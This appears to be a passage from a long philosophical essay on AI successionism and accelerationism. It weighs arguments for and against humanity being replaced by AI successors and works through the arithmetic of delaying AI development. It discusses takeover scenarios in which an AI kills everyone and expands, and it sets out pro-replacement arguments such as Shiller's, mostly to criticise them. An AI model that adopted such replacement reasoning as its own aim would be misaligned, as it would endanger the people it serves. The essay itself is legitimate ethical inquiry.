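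Hanson's welfare condition does exclude this future, though the standard it sets is low. Most humans who ever lived were poor foragers or farmers who lost about half their children before adulthood. Hanson also doesn't say whether every member of the civilisation has to be that content or only most of them, so a galaxy of happy workers that depended on a tortured minority might meet the condition.

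Competition wouldn't necessarily make successors suffer. The philosopher David Pearce has proposed redesigning minds to be guided by differences between mild and intense pleasure, without pain. But selection would favour whichever motives got the most done, and nobody knows whether those would be pleasant.

The fourth future contains endless copies of one contented mind. It partly suits Hanson, who wants the usual sort of lives but "a lot more of them". In *The Age of Em* he expects most emulated minds to be copies of fewer than a thousand people. But this future fits badly with his fear of cultures that have too little variety to adapt, and the e/acc founders want variety for a similar reason. If the copies could survive anything, neither Hanson nor the founders would have a reason to object.

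Musk told Patel that many copies of one robot are less interesting than variety. He argued from this that an AI devoted to understanding the universe would spare us, because eliminating humanity would add only a minuscule number of robots and the AI would never learn how humans would have developed. Patel replied that the AI might turn people into something it found more interesting, and that humans haven't tried to spread chimpanzees across the world. Musk answered that humans have made protected zones for chimpanzees. That is true, but living on a reserve would fall far short of the expanding human civilisation he says he wants.

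Most people would think that making a perfect copy of a person under torture made things worse, so it is hard to insist that a perfect copy of a happy person makes no difference. Variety may also matter. A library that held a million copies of one good novel could be improved by swapping most of them for other books.

### Whether consciousness helps a successor compete

If competition really did weed out "zombie" intelligences, as the e/acc founders expect, people could leave the second hard case to it.

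In philosophy, a zombie is a being that is physically identical to a person but feels nothing. It would do everything the person does, so selection could never favour one over the other. The founders must mean a machine that is built differently from a person, lacks consciousness, and performs worse because of that lack.

If consciousness appears automatically at some level of intelligence, as the founders also suppose, there would be no highly intelligent zombies for conscious machines to outcompete. If it doesn't, the founders need to show that consciousness does something that nothing else can do with as few resources. They don't try to show this, and they assume it when they contrast zombies with "conscious/higher-level forms of intelligence", treating "conscious" and "higher-level" as equivalent.

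Some evidence supports their view. Evolution produced conscious humans, and human brains use a lot of energy, so consciousness probably either does something useful or comes along with something that does. But this evidence is about brains, and machines might be able to do the same things without consciousness, just as aeroplanes fly without feathers. Even in brains, some abilities survive without awareness. People with blindsight, which is caused by damage to the visual cortex, can often point to objects that they say they can't see. They do it less well than people with normal sight, so this doesn't settle whether awareness helps.

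Bostrom argued in 2004 that competition might eliminate consciousness, and described two ways this could happen. In the first, uploaded minds hand over more and more of their work to specialised software, starting with arithmetic and then perhaps scheduling, translation and negotiation. The software does each job better than the mind did, and standard programs are easy to combine, so a mind that keeps doing the work itself loses business. Eventually the economy may consist entirely of such software, with no conscious being left to enjoy what it produces.

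In the second, the successors remain minds but lose most of what people enjoy. Bostrom suggested that humour, music, dancing and play may have evolved partly as displays, because being good at them is hard to fake. If future employers could inspect a mind's abilities directly, such displays would waste time. Minds that skipped them would do more work and make more copies of themselves.

He claimed only that people had no good reason to assume evolution would keep producing beings they care about, not that either of these outcomes would happen. He thought that under some conditions the only remedy would be a worldwide policy that changed which traits gave a competitive advantage. The e/acc founders would oppose that remedy because they want unrestricted competition.

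In his first route, Bostrom may underrate the drawbacks of splitting a mind into parts. Firms keep some work in-house because somebody has to explain outsourced tasks, check the results and notice when the plan no longer makes sense. Similarly, a mind that pools all its information might outcompete a market of separate parts. According to global workspace theory, a leading account of consciousness, this kind of pooling makes a brain conscious. If the theory is right, competition could favour conscious successors. But under a rival account, integrated information theory, ordinary digital computers have almost no consciousness however intelligently they behave, so a digital civilisation could outcompete every rival while feeling almost nothing.

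Hanson thinks people have almost no data on which beings have feelings. Each person can observe only their own mind from the inside and has to judge others by what they do and say. AI makes this harder, because a language model trained on human writing can talk fluently about feelings whether or not it has any.

Hanson's own welfare condition then becomes hard to apply. He could judge by behaviour, asking whether his descendants seek out their way of life and fight to keep it. But an unconscious machine might pass that test, and one that its owners had designed to love its job would pass easily. A successor civilisation could satisfy every check Hanson knew how to make and still contain no conscious beings, as in Bostrom's empty Disneyland.

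The shortage of data is a bigger problem for the e/acc founders than for Bostrom, because they are offering a reassurance, while his argument only requires the bad outcome to be possible. The shortage also gives people who share Faggella's concern for consciousness a practical reason to keep humans around, since successors might not be conscious and humans are among the few beings that almost everyone agrees are.

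### The dispute over "AI successionism"

In her May 2026 Vox article, Samuel calls people who consider AI humanity's rightful heir "AI successionists". By her definition, they think it wrong to hold AIs back or even to align them with human values, and they would hand the world over to AIs even if humans went extinct.

This description fits the boldest people at the symposium well but several of the others badly. Musk wants to give AIs particular values, including a concern for expanding human civilisation. Faggella would hand over only to a successor that met his standards. Samuel acknowledges that the guests were a mixed group and that some rejected the label. They included transhumanists, who hope to keep some version of the species going.

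The philosopher Émile Torres (2026), in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading*, complains instead that the label covers too few people. Torres thinks that most of Silicon Valley's leading thinkers want posthumans to take over, but hope to become those posthumans themselves by merging with machines or uploading their minds. AI successionists, in Torres's terms, would instead build new beings from scratch and let them displace us like an invasive species on an island. Torres calls both groups "pro-extinctionist" and fears that readers who hear only about the successionists will think everyone else is on humanity's side.

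Torres's examples vary in strength. Sam Altman has argued that people must merge with machines to survive superintelligence, and signed up with a company that hopes to preserve his brain for uploading. Eliezer Yudkowsky has wondered aloud whether humans are "kind of too sad in some ways" to keep around. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wrote that digital human minds "might someday help humanity transcend its physical limitations", but added that such minds carry risks. Torres admits that Amodei would probably never say publicly that humanity should die out.

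Torres separates creating posthumans from letting them replace ordinary humans, in order to include people like Amodei. Someone who accepts only the first holds what Torres calls the coexistence view. Torres thinks this view is hopeless, because ordinary humans would be useless to posthumans and would use up resources the posthumans wanted.

That may well be a good prediction, but people who believe in coexistence don't support extinction just because their plans might lead to it. A town council that builds a bypass may ruin the shops on the high street without wanting to. Critics can fairly accuse it of ignoring a foreseeable result, which is serious but different from wanting that result. "Pro-extinctionist" also covers support for very different events. If everyone alive chose to upload, and it worked, the biological species would end without anyone losing their life.

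Torres is right, though, that talk of merging can make replacement sound gentler than it would be. A biologist at the New York symposium was excited about merging humans with AI and then letting the AI direct its own evolution. He told Samuel that only a select group of people would make it through. For everyone else, it might not matter much whether their replacements had once been human.

A week later Torres extended the criticism to Scott Alexander, who had written in an open letter to the psychologist Steven Pinker that banning smarter-than-human AI forever would mean "a permanent civilizational childhood or an early grave". Some readers took him to prefer human disempowerment, and Torres considers him a pro-extinctionist. But people can lose power without dying out. Alexander also places a strict condition on a successor's values, since he wants scientists to solve the alignment problem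 before anyone builds the AI that he hopes will lead to a utopia.

Torres also writes that nearly all of the world's 8.3 billion people don't want AI or any other digital posthumans to take over. Torres cites no survey for this, but the successionists don't claim to have public support. At the symposium, former congressman Brad Carson said that AI should remain a tool, and Faggella told him he was in "probably the only room in the country" where most people disagreed with him.

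Samuel thinks successionists go wrong by asking which species is more valuable without saying to whom. In her view, value is always value to someone, "and we're valuable to us". This gives people a reason to defend themselves, but it doesn't show that they would be right to prevent successors from ever existing, since those successors would be valuable to themselves. One commenter in the LessWrong discussion *alignment and succession the ideology of successionism* argues that anyone who says what makes things valuable has to accept that something else might have more of that quality. The commenter thinks many versions of succession are obviously bad and wants great care before any irreversible change, but considers it illegitimate to rule out every version now.

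## What would be lost if humanity died out

How bad a succession would be depends partly on what happens to the people it replaces. The human species could end in at least three ways and leave the same successors. Something could kill everyone. People could stop having children, and the last generation could die of old age. Or each generation could alter itself a little more, through gene editing, implants or uploading, until a biologist would no longer call anyone human.

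Human extinction could involve four kinds of loss, which don't always occur together. People alive at the time could suffer or die early. Billions of future people might never be born. Traditions and projects could stop, from Welsh poetry to the search for a cure for cancer. And the species itself would be gone. If everyone freely chose not to have children, nobody would have to die early, but there would still be no future generations. Gradual change could end the species while its traditions and projects continued.

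*Unpicking Extinction*, a forum overview of the debate, credits Torres with separating the process of going extinct from the fact of being extinct. Torres imagines two worlds, one with 11 billion people and one with 10 billion, and a disaster that kills 10 billion in each, leaving no survivors in the second. Anyone who thinks the second disaster is much worse believes that being extinct involves some further loss, such as all the happiness and discovery that would have followed. Torres thinks the second disaster is no worse, because nobody is left to suffer that loss.

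This makes Torres's hostility to AI successionists narrower than it looks. If people freely stopped having children and left the planet to machines, Torres could object only to how it happened or to the machines, because in Torres's view the absence of humans is not bad in itself.

### Total utilitarianism and Shiller's argument

Total utilitarians add up the well-being in every life that will ever exist and prefer the outcome with the largest sum. They don't care what a happy mind is made of. If successors lived as well as humans but needed fewer resources, more of them could exist, and total utilitarians would welcome the replacement.

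Total utilitarians would count killing as a harm, but a large enough benefit could outweigh it. If 8.3 billion people each lost about 40 years, they would lose roughly 330 billion years of life in total. A trillion equally happy successors would together live that many years in four months. Total utilitarians would still prefer a peaceful route to the same successors, since it would avoid the loss.

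Some theories could favor the successors even if they didn't live well. In *A good exit*, Handfield reviews the repugnant conclusion, a familiar difficulty for theories that treat extra lives as valuable. Suppose 8 billion people have lives worth 80 units each, for a total of 640 billion. A trillion beings with lives barely worth living, at one unit each, would have a total of 1,000 billion, so a strict total utilitarian would have to prefer them.

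The philosopher Derek Shiller, in *In Defense of Artificial Replacement* (2017), argues for replacing humanity with beings who live better than we do. He doesn't commit himself to total utilitarianism and hopes to persuade people who hold other views. His argument has four premises and a conclusion:

1. People will be able to build artificial minds that resemble natural ones in every way that matters morally, including consciousness.
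2. It will be comparatively easy to leave out human failings such as ageing, cruelty and desires that nothing can satisfy.
3. Where people can greatly improve the well-being of future generations at a comparatively low cost to themselves, they should do so, even if this changes who will exist.
4. Land, energy and materials are limited, and artificial creatures could use them to live much better lives than humans do.
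5. So once such creatures are possible, people should engineer the extinction of the human race and devote its resources to them.

Shiller assumes the first two premises and defends the third with an analogy to climate change. Most people think it would be wrong to ruin the climate for a small profit, even if the victims would never have existed otherwise. If it is wrong to make the future much worse for a small benefit, he says, it is hard to see why we would have no reason to make it much better through a small sacrifice. He adds that nearly every policy with long-run effects does some harm, so if only harms counted, hardly anything would be permissible.

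Shiller also answers three objections. The first is that weakness and struggle give human lives their depth. He replies that designers could include as much struggle as was good for their creations, and that evolution is unlikely to have produced the ideal amount. The second is that medicine could perfect humans instead. He says that starting afresh is probably easier than repairing an old design, and that human bodies would still need farmland. The third is that diversity would be lost. He replies that artificial creatures could vary more than people do, and that a "token number" of humans could live on in small communities.

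Shiller rules out force and suicide as ways of replacing humanity. He imagines each generation having fewer children, with the last humans keeping company with their artificial progeny. He would let anyone who wanted children have them. He leaves open whether replacement is a duty, calling it only the "good and decent thing" to do.

Shiller's third premise could justify much harsher measures. It allows any harm that is small compared with the benefit, and compulsory sterilisation would be a small harm compared with a million years of the perpetual utopia he hopes for. His ban on force therefore needs another basis, and he does mention a right to reproductive autonomy. But if people have rights that no benefit can override, however large, then a comparison of well-being isn't enough to show that they should let themselves be replaced.

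The fourth premise is weaker if successors spread beyond the Earth, as most accelerationists expect. The Earth catches less than one two-billionth of the Sun's light, so successors could leave the whole planet to humans and give up almost none of the Sun's energy. A strict maximiser would still object, because the sunlight that reaches the Earth could power about nine million billion minds at 20 watts each. But someone who only wanted a vast and happy civilisation would not need to end the human one. Shiller's own token communities would keep humanity from going extinct.

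Shiller grants that readers may treat the argument as a reason to reject one of its assumptions. They could deny that anyone can make or recognise conscious machines, insist that humans have a value that successors couldn't replace, or hold that we owe little to people who don't yet exist. He calls the last view extreme, though several philosophers have defended versions of it.

### People who would never exist

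On a person-affecting view, one outcome is worse than another only if it is worse for somebody. Killing everyone would be terrible for each victim, but a child who is never conceived isn't worse off, because there is no such child. Voluntary childlessness would therefore be bad only to the extent that it harmed people already alive, and gradual change would be acceptable if it went well for the people who changed.

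But a person-affecting view also removes the main reason for creating successors. If nobody ever builds a galaxy of happy machines, no machine is worse off, because those machines never exist. An accelerationist therefore can't use the view to dismiss the loss of future humans while still counting the absence of future machines as a loss.

Handfield points out that the species will end eventually because the stars will burn out, so people can choose only between earlier and later extinction. Delaying extinction helps the generation that would otherwise have been the last. The later generation that becomes the last instead can't complain that earlier extinction would have been better for it, since it would never have existed. On a person-affecting view, there is therefore always a reason to wait a little longer. Handfield doubts that waiting will always be right. He expects impartial reasons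 will eventually favour ending the species, while the people then alive still have strong personal reasons to go on.

Contractualists ask what people could justify to one another. In T. M. Scanlon's version, an act is wrong if someone could reasonably reject any principle that allowed it, and objections can be made only on behalf of individuals. Finneron-Burns (2017), in *What's wrong with human extinction?*, considers four reasons extinction might be wrong: it would prevent millions of people from being born, end rational life and civilisation, cause pain or death, and cause psychological trauma. She thinks a contractualist can accept only the last two, since only these give an actual person grounds for complaint.

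Killing is then wrong no matter how good the successors are, because every victim could reject a principle that allowed it. Voluntary childlessness is usually permissible, but if most people gave up having children and forced the rest to do the same, a woman who wanted a family could reasonably object. The same limit would apply to gradual change, so nobody could force a reluctant neighbour to upload.

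Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, object to this dismissal of people who are never born. Their objection could be supported by Derek Parfit's suggestion that coming into existence can be good for a person even though she wouldn't have been worse off otherwise. If so, possible people might have some claim on us. But possible machines might too, so the objection wouldn't by itself favour humans over successors.

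### Projects that depend on later people

In Boston Review's *Death and the Afterlife*, the philosopher Samuel Scheffler argues that humanity's survival matters more to us, in one respect, than our own. He asks you to imagine that you will live a full life but the Earth will be destroyed 30 days after your death. He expects most people would find that much of what they do had lost its point. Someone working on a cure for cancer, for example, might well stop. Yet people carry on with their work even though they know they will die.

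Fear for one's grandchildren explains part of the reaction, so a version without a sudden disaster is a better test. In P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men*, people become infertile and the population ages towards extinction. The infertility itself shortens no one's life, but despair spreads. Handfield describes James Lenman's similar idea that the prospect of extinction would feel to a whole generation the way infertility feels to a couple who had counted on having children. Handfield considers this the most powerful reason to prolong the species, but thinks it applies mainly to people living near the end. He says that if everyone gave up philosophy tomorrow, his own projects would be damaged more than Plato's.

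Successors might prevent much of this loss. Danaher, in *Why we should create artificial offspring*, suggests that beings with both human and non-human qualities could supply the "collective afterlife" that gives our lives meaning. Some projects would pass to them more easily than others. A mathematician could leave an unfinished proof to a machine much as she might leave it to a student, but a cancer researcher's work would be of little use to beings without cells. A Welsh poet would want readers who knew the language and cared about it.

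Danaher's suggestion works best for successors who keep many of our interests, but Hanson expects them to have very strange ones. The more a person agrees with Hanson's forecast, the less comfort she can take from Danaher's suggestion. How humans are replaced also matters, because people who changed gradually would have time to finish their work or pass it on, while victims of a sudden attack could only hope that their killers valued it.

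### The value of the species itself

In *On the survival of humanity*, Frick (2017) argues that humanity has final value, meaning it is valuable for its own sake. We can respond to such value by protecting the thing that has it, without trying to create as many happy people as possible. Frick also thinks we should preserve humanity in a flourishing state, so keeping a few miserable survivors alive wouldn't be enough.

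In a later paper, *‘Humanity’*, Finneron-Burns argues that someone can cherish the Great Sphinx without wanting more sphinxes, but because humans die, people can preserve humanity only by having children. She compares humanity to a forest, which can last only if new trees replace the old ones.

Frick says that humanity is special because of its capacities for language, reason, morality, art, science and a sense of history. Flourishing successors could have all of these, so if the capacities are what matter, the value would survive. But Frick also cites the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who thought we have reason to keep valuable things that already exist even when we could replace them with something slightly better. Most people would regret the demolition of Notre-Dame even if a finer cathedral went up in its place. On this view, replacing humanity would be a real loss however it happened, though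 a great enough benefit might outweigh it.

Some writers avoid the problem by defining "humanity" broadly. Nick Bostrom uses it for intelligent life that originated on Earth. The philosopher Toby Ord would include any new kinds of moral agents that humans give rise to. Under either definition, preventing the extinction of humanity does not necessarily require human beings to survive.

Finneron-Burns prefers to define humanity as human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing. On this definition, humanity would be extinct if uploads or AIs replaced us, even if they could do everything we do. She concludes that a future with intelligent life but no humans would be no better than plain human extinction. That is hard to accept. If the last woman on a dying Earth could leave a flourishing artificial civilisation behind her by pressing a button, she would surely have some reason to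 press it, even if she would much rather have left grandchildren.

Mogensen observes in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that even people who are confident that humanity's survival is good must settle how good it is before they can decide what priority to give it. Someone who accepts Frick's view might refuse to trade humanity for a modest improvement but be unsure about trading it for a galaxy of much happier minds.

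The table below assumes that flourishing successors follow in every case and that people freely choose to be childless or to change.

| View | Killing | Childlessness | Gradual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total utilitarianism | Acceptable if total well-being ends up higher | Good if total well-being ends up higher | Good if total well-being ends up higher |
| Person-affecting views | Terrible for the victims | Bad only if the living suffer | Depends on how it goes for those who change |
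| Contractualism | Wrong | Usually permissible | Usually permissible |
| Scheffler's view | Projects end abruptly | A loss unless successors continue the projects | Probably the smallest loss |
| Frick's view | A loss, besides the wrong to the victims | A loss if the value belongs to this species | Depends on how much of humanity remains |

### Killing and risk without consent

Even if successors would be worth as much as humans, that would not justify killing humans to make room for them. A newborn baby is worth as much as any other human, but nobody thinks a couple may kill an elderly neighbour because his house would suit a larger and happier family. People of equal worth are entitled to equal protection, including protection from being killed to make room for someone better off. Successors would have the same protection once they existed, so humans could not delete them whenever it was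 convenient. Until then, there are no successors whose lives could be saved by killing humans.

A total utilitarian can treat the ban on killing as a useful rule and break it when doing so would increase total welfare by enough. Someone who uses this reasoning to justify killing humans so that machines can replace them should also agree that a dictator could justify a massacre if happier citizens would fill the country afterwards.

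The more realistic case is a developer who doesn't want to kill anyone but accepts some chance of doing so. If a project had a 5 per cent chance of killing all 8.3 billion people, the expected number of deaths would be 415 million, and nearly everyone put at risk would have had no say in the project.

We can't require everyone's consent for every risk. Airliners fly over the houses of people who never agreed to it, and if any one householder could stop them, nobody could fly. We accept the risk because it is tiny, airlines take precautions, most people benefit from air travel in some way, and governments can ground unsafe planes. A developer of powerful AI could likewise point to benefits for the people at risk, such as cures for disease, though it is hard to weigh these against the danger of haste. But the developer couldn't justify the risk to them by describing how happy the successors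 would be, just as the possibility that a nicer family might one day live on the site gives a householder under a flight path no reason to accept a 5 per cent chance of death.

No vote could get the consent of all 8.3 billion people either, and children couldn't give it. But a public decision, with independent checks and the power to stop the project, would at least give people some control over the risk, which they don't have when a private company proceeds on its own estimate.

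### Retiring on investments

Hanson hopes that nobody will have to die. In 2023 he suggested that older minds displaced by improved descendants might retire peacefully to the margins of society and live off their investments. Retirement would end human control but not the species, since retired humans could still have children.

If the economy doubled every month, which Hanson thinks possible, and investments kept pace, $1,000 would become about $4 million in a year. Even a tiny share of such an economy could support a person comfortably, provided that land and food prices didn't rise just as fast. But people need something to invest, and the poorest half of the world owns only about 2 per cent of its wealth, so they would depend on gifts or tax-funded support.

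Hanson admits that peaceful retirement is far from assured if the new world changes as much culturally in a decade as ours would in a thousand years. At that rate, a 30-year retirement would require property rights to survive 3,000 years' worth of change, and courts today would probably enforce few, if any, title deeds from 1000 BC.

The other doubt is whether property rights bind the stronger party. In 1868 the United States signed a treaty that reserved the Black Hills for the Sioux. Prospectors found gold there in 1874, and Congress took the land in 1877. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld an award of more than $100 million, but the Sioux have refused the money because they want the land.

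Owners who lose power don't always lose their property. The Duke of Westminster's family has owned much of Mayfair since 1677, although dukes no longer run Britain. The people who took over from the dukes owned houses and businesses under the same laws, so they had good reason to keep those laws secure. Hanson hopes that AIs will likewise depend on the same courts as humans. But American settlers respected each other's property while taking land from the Sioux. Laws protected the weaker group only where the stronger one couldn't easily set it apart, and humans would be very easy to set apart from machines.

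### Speciesism and the human prejudice

Larry Page complained that Musk was being "speciesist," a word that the psychologist Richard Ryder coined in 1970 and the philosopher Peter Singer made famous. They used it to describe treating animals' interests as less important merely because the animals aren't human, which they compared to racism. For AI, it would mean treating a conscious machine's suffering as less important merely because the machine isn't human.

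The charge doesn't apply to many of the objections to human extinction. Someone who doesn't want a machine to kill her doesn't have to think humans are superior to machines, since she would object just as strongly to being killed by a human. The charge applies more directly to people who think human survival matters apart from any harm to individuals.

The English philosopher Bernard Williams defended that attitude in a late lecture, "The Human Prejudice". *A Sensible Speciesism?* (Grau, 2016) sets out and defends his argument. Williams agreed that humans have no special importance from the point of view of the universe, because the universe has no point of view. He thought that human beings simply matter more to us. He asked opponents who base moral status on qualities such as sentience or rationality why they chose those qualities. If they say that these qualities matter to us, then so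 does being human. If they say that the world is better for containing them, he thought they were imagining that the universe approved of their view.

Williams also imagined aliens, wiser and kinder than us, who concluded that the universe would be better off without us. He suspected that philosophers who had given up the human prejudice might feel obliged to collaborate with the aliens. People who resisted could appeal to loyalty to their species, much as members of a small nation might defend their culture against a larger one that wanted to absorb it. He knew that such loyalties have caused much violence, but he didn't think this made them all illegitimate.

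The bioethicist Julian Savulescu replies that his side doesn't need a cosmic order, because it can appeal to things that humans value and to the plain badness of suffering. Grau answers that Williams did not object to someone valuing sentience rather than humanity, so long as she doesn't claim firmer foundations for her values. The university teaching notes *Bernard Williams, The “Human Prejudice” (“privilege”)* make a related objection to Williams, that a person can judge from an entirely human point of view that humans are *not* more important, just as Williams judged that they are.

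That objection seems right, so Williams can show that people who love their species aren't confused, but not that Page is confused for lacking that love.

Loyalty also justifies less than some of its defenders might like. A Welsh speaker can want Welsh to survive, teach it to her children and vote for Welsh schools without believing that English speakers matter less. Similarly, people could refuse to build their own replacements, or defend themselves against them, without being entitled to torture a conscious machine. Grau claims only that being human can count morally, and leaves open when and how much.

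If Hanson is right that AIs are our descendants, family loyalty might give us a reason to favour them that we wouldn't have for Williams's aliens. But parents who are loyal to their children don't usually think it would be acceptable for the children to kill them to take their property.

### Which kinds of acceptance hold up

Predicting that humanity will be replaced doesn't commit someone to accepting any of these losses. There is a strong case that replacement is permissible if people freely choose to have no children or to change, and flourishing successors follow. Total utilitarians, contractualists and people with person-affecting views could all accept that case, for different reasons. Those who share Frick's attachment to humanity could also accept it and still grieve.

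To call such an ending *good*, Shiller also has to show that the successors' lives would be better and that those lives are possible only if humanity dies out rather than sharing the universe with them. The second claim is very doubtful for anyone who expects the successors to settle other stars.

Killing people to make way for successors has almost no support outside strict total utilitarianism. Even on that view, the killers would have to be right that the successors would flourish and that no peaceful route would do nearly as well. A commenter under *Unpicking Extinction* also finds it hard to think of anyone who would murder him as a worthy successor. Beings that killed eight billion people for a little more sunlight would probably not treat one another very well either.

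Hanson's objection to killing makes his position more defensible than that of Land or the e/acc founders, who have no rule against it. The researcher at Faggella's symposium who said it would be okay if no humans survived didn't say how they would die, and nobody can judge the remark without knowing that.

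## Whether the view is a reason to go faster

Accelerationists who don't insist on human survival still have to work out whether haste would produce the growth they want. One reason to think it would is that stars burn whether or not anyone uses their light. In *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom (2003) estimated the loss from delay. He assumed that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies around ours, contains 10¹³ stars, and that a computer powered by one star could perform 10⁴² operations per second. A human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷, so the supercluster could run about 10³⁸ human-like minds at once. If each mind lived for a century, every second of delay in settling the supercluster would mean about 10²⁹ fewer lives. Even with only ten billion biological humans around each star, it would mean more than ten trillion fewer.

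Bostrom nevertheless concluded that safety matters far more than speed. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any realistic delay in settling them would last years or decades. Never settling them would lose everything. He calculated that cutting the risk of that failure by one percentage point would be worth a delay of more than ten million years.

The sum is short. Let T be the number of years for which the resources stay usable, d the length of the delay, and r the probability that growth fails for good. If each year of use is worth the same, the expected value of the future is

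V = (1 − r) × (T − d)

A delay that is short compared with T pays for itself if it lowers r by at least

(1 − r) × d/T

If T is a billion years and r is small, a delay of ten million years has to lower the risk by about one percentage point to be worthwhile, which matches Bostrom's figure.

### Six weeks

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay pretraining, the first stage of building its next model, by at least six weeks. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that he wanted time to improve security and alignment, and that no particular incident prompted the decision.

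Six weeks (0.115 years) is about one part in 8.7 billion of a billion-year span. During a delay, the expansion of the universe also carries galaxies out of reach. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, puts that loss at about one part in five billion a year, or one in 43 billion over six weeks. Together, these losses mean the delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk of permanent failure by at least about one in seven billion.

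Even this overstates the loss, because other companies kept working. Amodei says that American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart, so a six-week delay at one of them probably sets the world back by less than six weeks.

But the same calculation can also count against a delay. If the delay *raised* the risk by one in seven billion, perhaps by letting a more careless company take the lead, someone who cared only about growth should oppose it. The amount of wasted starlight is too small to matter either way, so the argument has to be about how the delay affects the risk.

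An accelerationist could say that going faster is safer, because an asteroid or a supervolcano could end a civilisation confined to one planet, and better technology might remove those dangers. In *On the Value of Advancing Progress*, Ord infers from the fossil record that natural causes have less than a one in 1,000 chance of wiping humans out in a century. At that upper limit, six weeks of exposure carries a risk of about one in 870,000, which is thousands of times worse than the lost starlight. Man-made dangers are probably larger. If nuclear war and engineered plagues together had a 0.1 per cent chance each year of ending growth for good, a six-week delay would have to lower the risk from AI by about one in 8,700 to make up for the exposure, say from 5 per cent to 4.99. That is still a small reduction to expect from six weeks' work on safety, but a delay of 50 years might well not lower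 the risk enough.

Ord's main point is that the value of speeding up progress depends on what ends civilisation. If an outside event such as the death of the stars fixes the date, moving all progress forward by a year replaces a year at today's level with an extra year at the final, much higher level. If civilisation is going to destroy itself with something it invents, moving progress forward brings the end forward too, so a year at today's level is lost without being replaced. Ord compares this to skipping a good early track on an album that keeps improving. He doesn't say which ending is more likely. If the final years would be ten times as good as the present ones, speeding up is worthwhile on average when the chance of a fixed end date is above 10 per cent.

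Impatience could also justify haste. Someone who valued each year 1 per cent less than the one before would accept the six-week delay only if it cut the risk by at least about one in 900. But she would also value anything that happened in 1,000 years at about one twenty-thousandth of the same thing today. Light takes 100,000 years to cross the Milky Way, so she would have almost no reason to care about a galactic civilisation.

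Bostrom has since argued, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), for moving fairly quickly for the sake of people already alive. He supposes that a successful superintelligence would give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, so people would live another 1,400 years on average instead of 40. Launching at once would then be better than never launching as long as the chance of killing everybody was below about 97 per cent, because 3 per cent of 1,400 years is 42 years, which is more than 40. When he assumes that safety improves over time, he usually finds that it is best to wait briefly or not at all.

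About 170,000 people die every day, so if a six-week delay held up such medicine by the full six weeks, about seven million people would miss it. To make up for that, the delay would have to cut the risk of killing all 8.3 billion people by about one in 1,200. This is a much better argument for haste than wasted starlight, but it appeals to the value of particular human lives, so an accelerationist who treats human survival as optional can't use it.

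### What counts as failure

*Astronomical Waste* defines an existential risk as one that would destroy Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential. Human extinction alone doesn't count if it leaves successors. The definition includes an AI that killed everyone, finished its task and switched itself off, as well as the permanently confined civilisation that Hanson fears, but not an AI that killed everyone and then filled the galaxy.

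This changes which precautions are worth taking. Suppose a company could launch an AI today with a 10 per cent chance that it kills everyone and keeps expanding, and a 2 per cent chance that it kills everyone and stalls. Another year of safety work would halve the first risk and leave the second unchanged. Waiting would therefore raise the chance that humans survive by five percentage points. The growth-only accelerationist would gain nothing from this and lose a year, so she should launch. If the extra work also resulted in an AI that was disposed to stay in the solar system, she would count that as a disaster.

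The two sides would often agree in practice, at least for now. Machines can't yet mine their own metals or run their own power stations, so a plague that killed all the people would stop the machines as well. An AI might also wreck the electricity grid before it could run one, and slightly reducing that risk could justify Anthropic's six weeks on either view. Once machines could maintain themselves, keeping humans alive would do little to protect growth, and a growth-only accelerationist would have no reason to give up any growth for it.

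### Aliens as substitutes

The sums so far assume that space stays empty unless something from Earth fills it. Bostrom noted in 2003 that this becomes less certain for larger regions, because another civilisation might get there first. Hanson, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *If Loud Aliens Explain Human Earliness, Quiet Aliens Are Also Rare*, estimated when that might happen.

Hanson and colleagues try to explain why humans appeared so early. Evolution probably had to pass several very unlikely steps to produce a technological species. If there are n such steps, the chance that a planet has passed them all rises with the nth power of the time available, so with six steps, doubling the time multiplies the chance by 64. Most civilisations should then arise on planets around small stars, some of which burn for trillions of years. Yet humans appeared when the universe was only 13.8 billion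 years old. Hanson and colleagues suggest that expanding civilisations will soon occupy most of space, so a species can evolve independently only before those civilisations arrive.

The team infers that these aliens expand at more than half the speed of light, because nobody has seen them. Slow expanders would appear as enormous patches in the sky, whereas fast ones would follow so closely behind their own light that they would already control most places from which astronomers could see them. The team estimates that such civilisations already control 40 to 50 per cent of the universe's volume, that each will eventually hold between 100,000 and 30 million galaxies, and that our descendants could meet one in roughly 200 million to 2 billion years.

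If nothing ever left Earth, the nearest aliens would take roughly 400 million to 4 billion years to get here, about twice as long as they would take to meet our descendants halfway. They would fill the galaxies in between sooner. To someone who doesn't mind which civilisation does the growing, one from Earth would therefore add only a head start. A head start averaging a billion years would add a tenth of the region's total value if the resources last ten billion years, or a thousandth if they last a trillion.

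This makes success less valuable, but it still doesn't give a reason to go faster. A six-week delay takes six weeks from a billion-year head start, so cutting the risk by about one in 8.7 billion is enough to justify it.

Aliens are a much better substitute for humans on this view than on most others. The forum post *Longtermist implications of aliens Space-Faring Civilizations* sets out two hypotheses, that spacefaring civilisations will claim most resources with or without us, and that ours would produce about as much value as theirs. If both are true, it suggests, people who care about the distant future might do better to improve the values of whatever leaves Earth than to prevent extinction. Someone who is neutral about successors' values has to accept something close to the second hypothesis. But she can't follow the advice, because she doesn't think one set of values is better than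 another, so she just has less reason to care what happens on Earth.

All this depends on a model with three adjustable numbers, and no one has observed any aliens. Humans may not be so early if planets around small stars can't support advanced life. Assuming six hard steps and no planet habitable for more than ten billion years, Hanson and colleagues still place humanity among roughly the first tenth of civilisations to appear, but a one-in-ten coincidence hardly needs aliens to explain it. *Autonomous AI-Cosmoindustry and the Quiet Expansion Filter* (2026) questions the evidence on speed. Machines might expand without changing how their territory looks, in which case an empty-looking sky is much weaker evidence of how fast they expand.

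Given this much doubt, a growth-only accelerationist should plan mostly as if everything depended on Earth. Suppose, in the trillion-year case, that there is a 10 per cent chance that Earth is alone. Failure would lose a trillion years of use if Earth is alone and a billion if it isn't, so the first possibility accounts for about 99 per cent of the expected loss.

### Fisher's theorem

The case against central control in *Notes on e/acc principles and tenets* relies partly on Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection.

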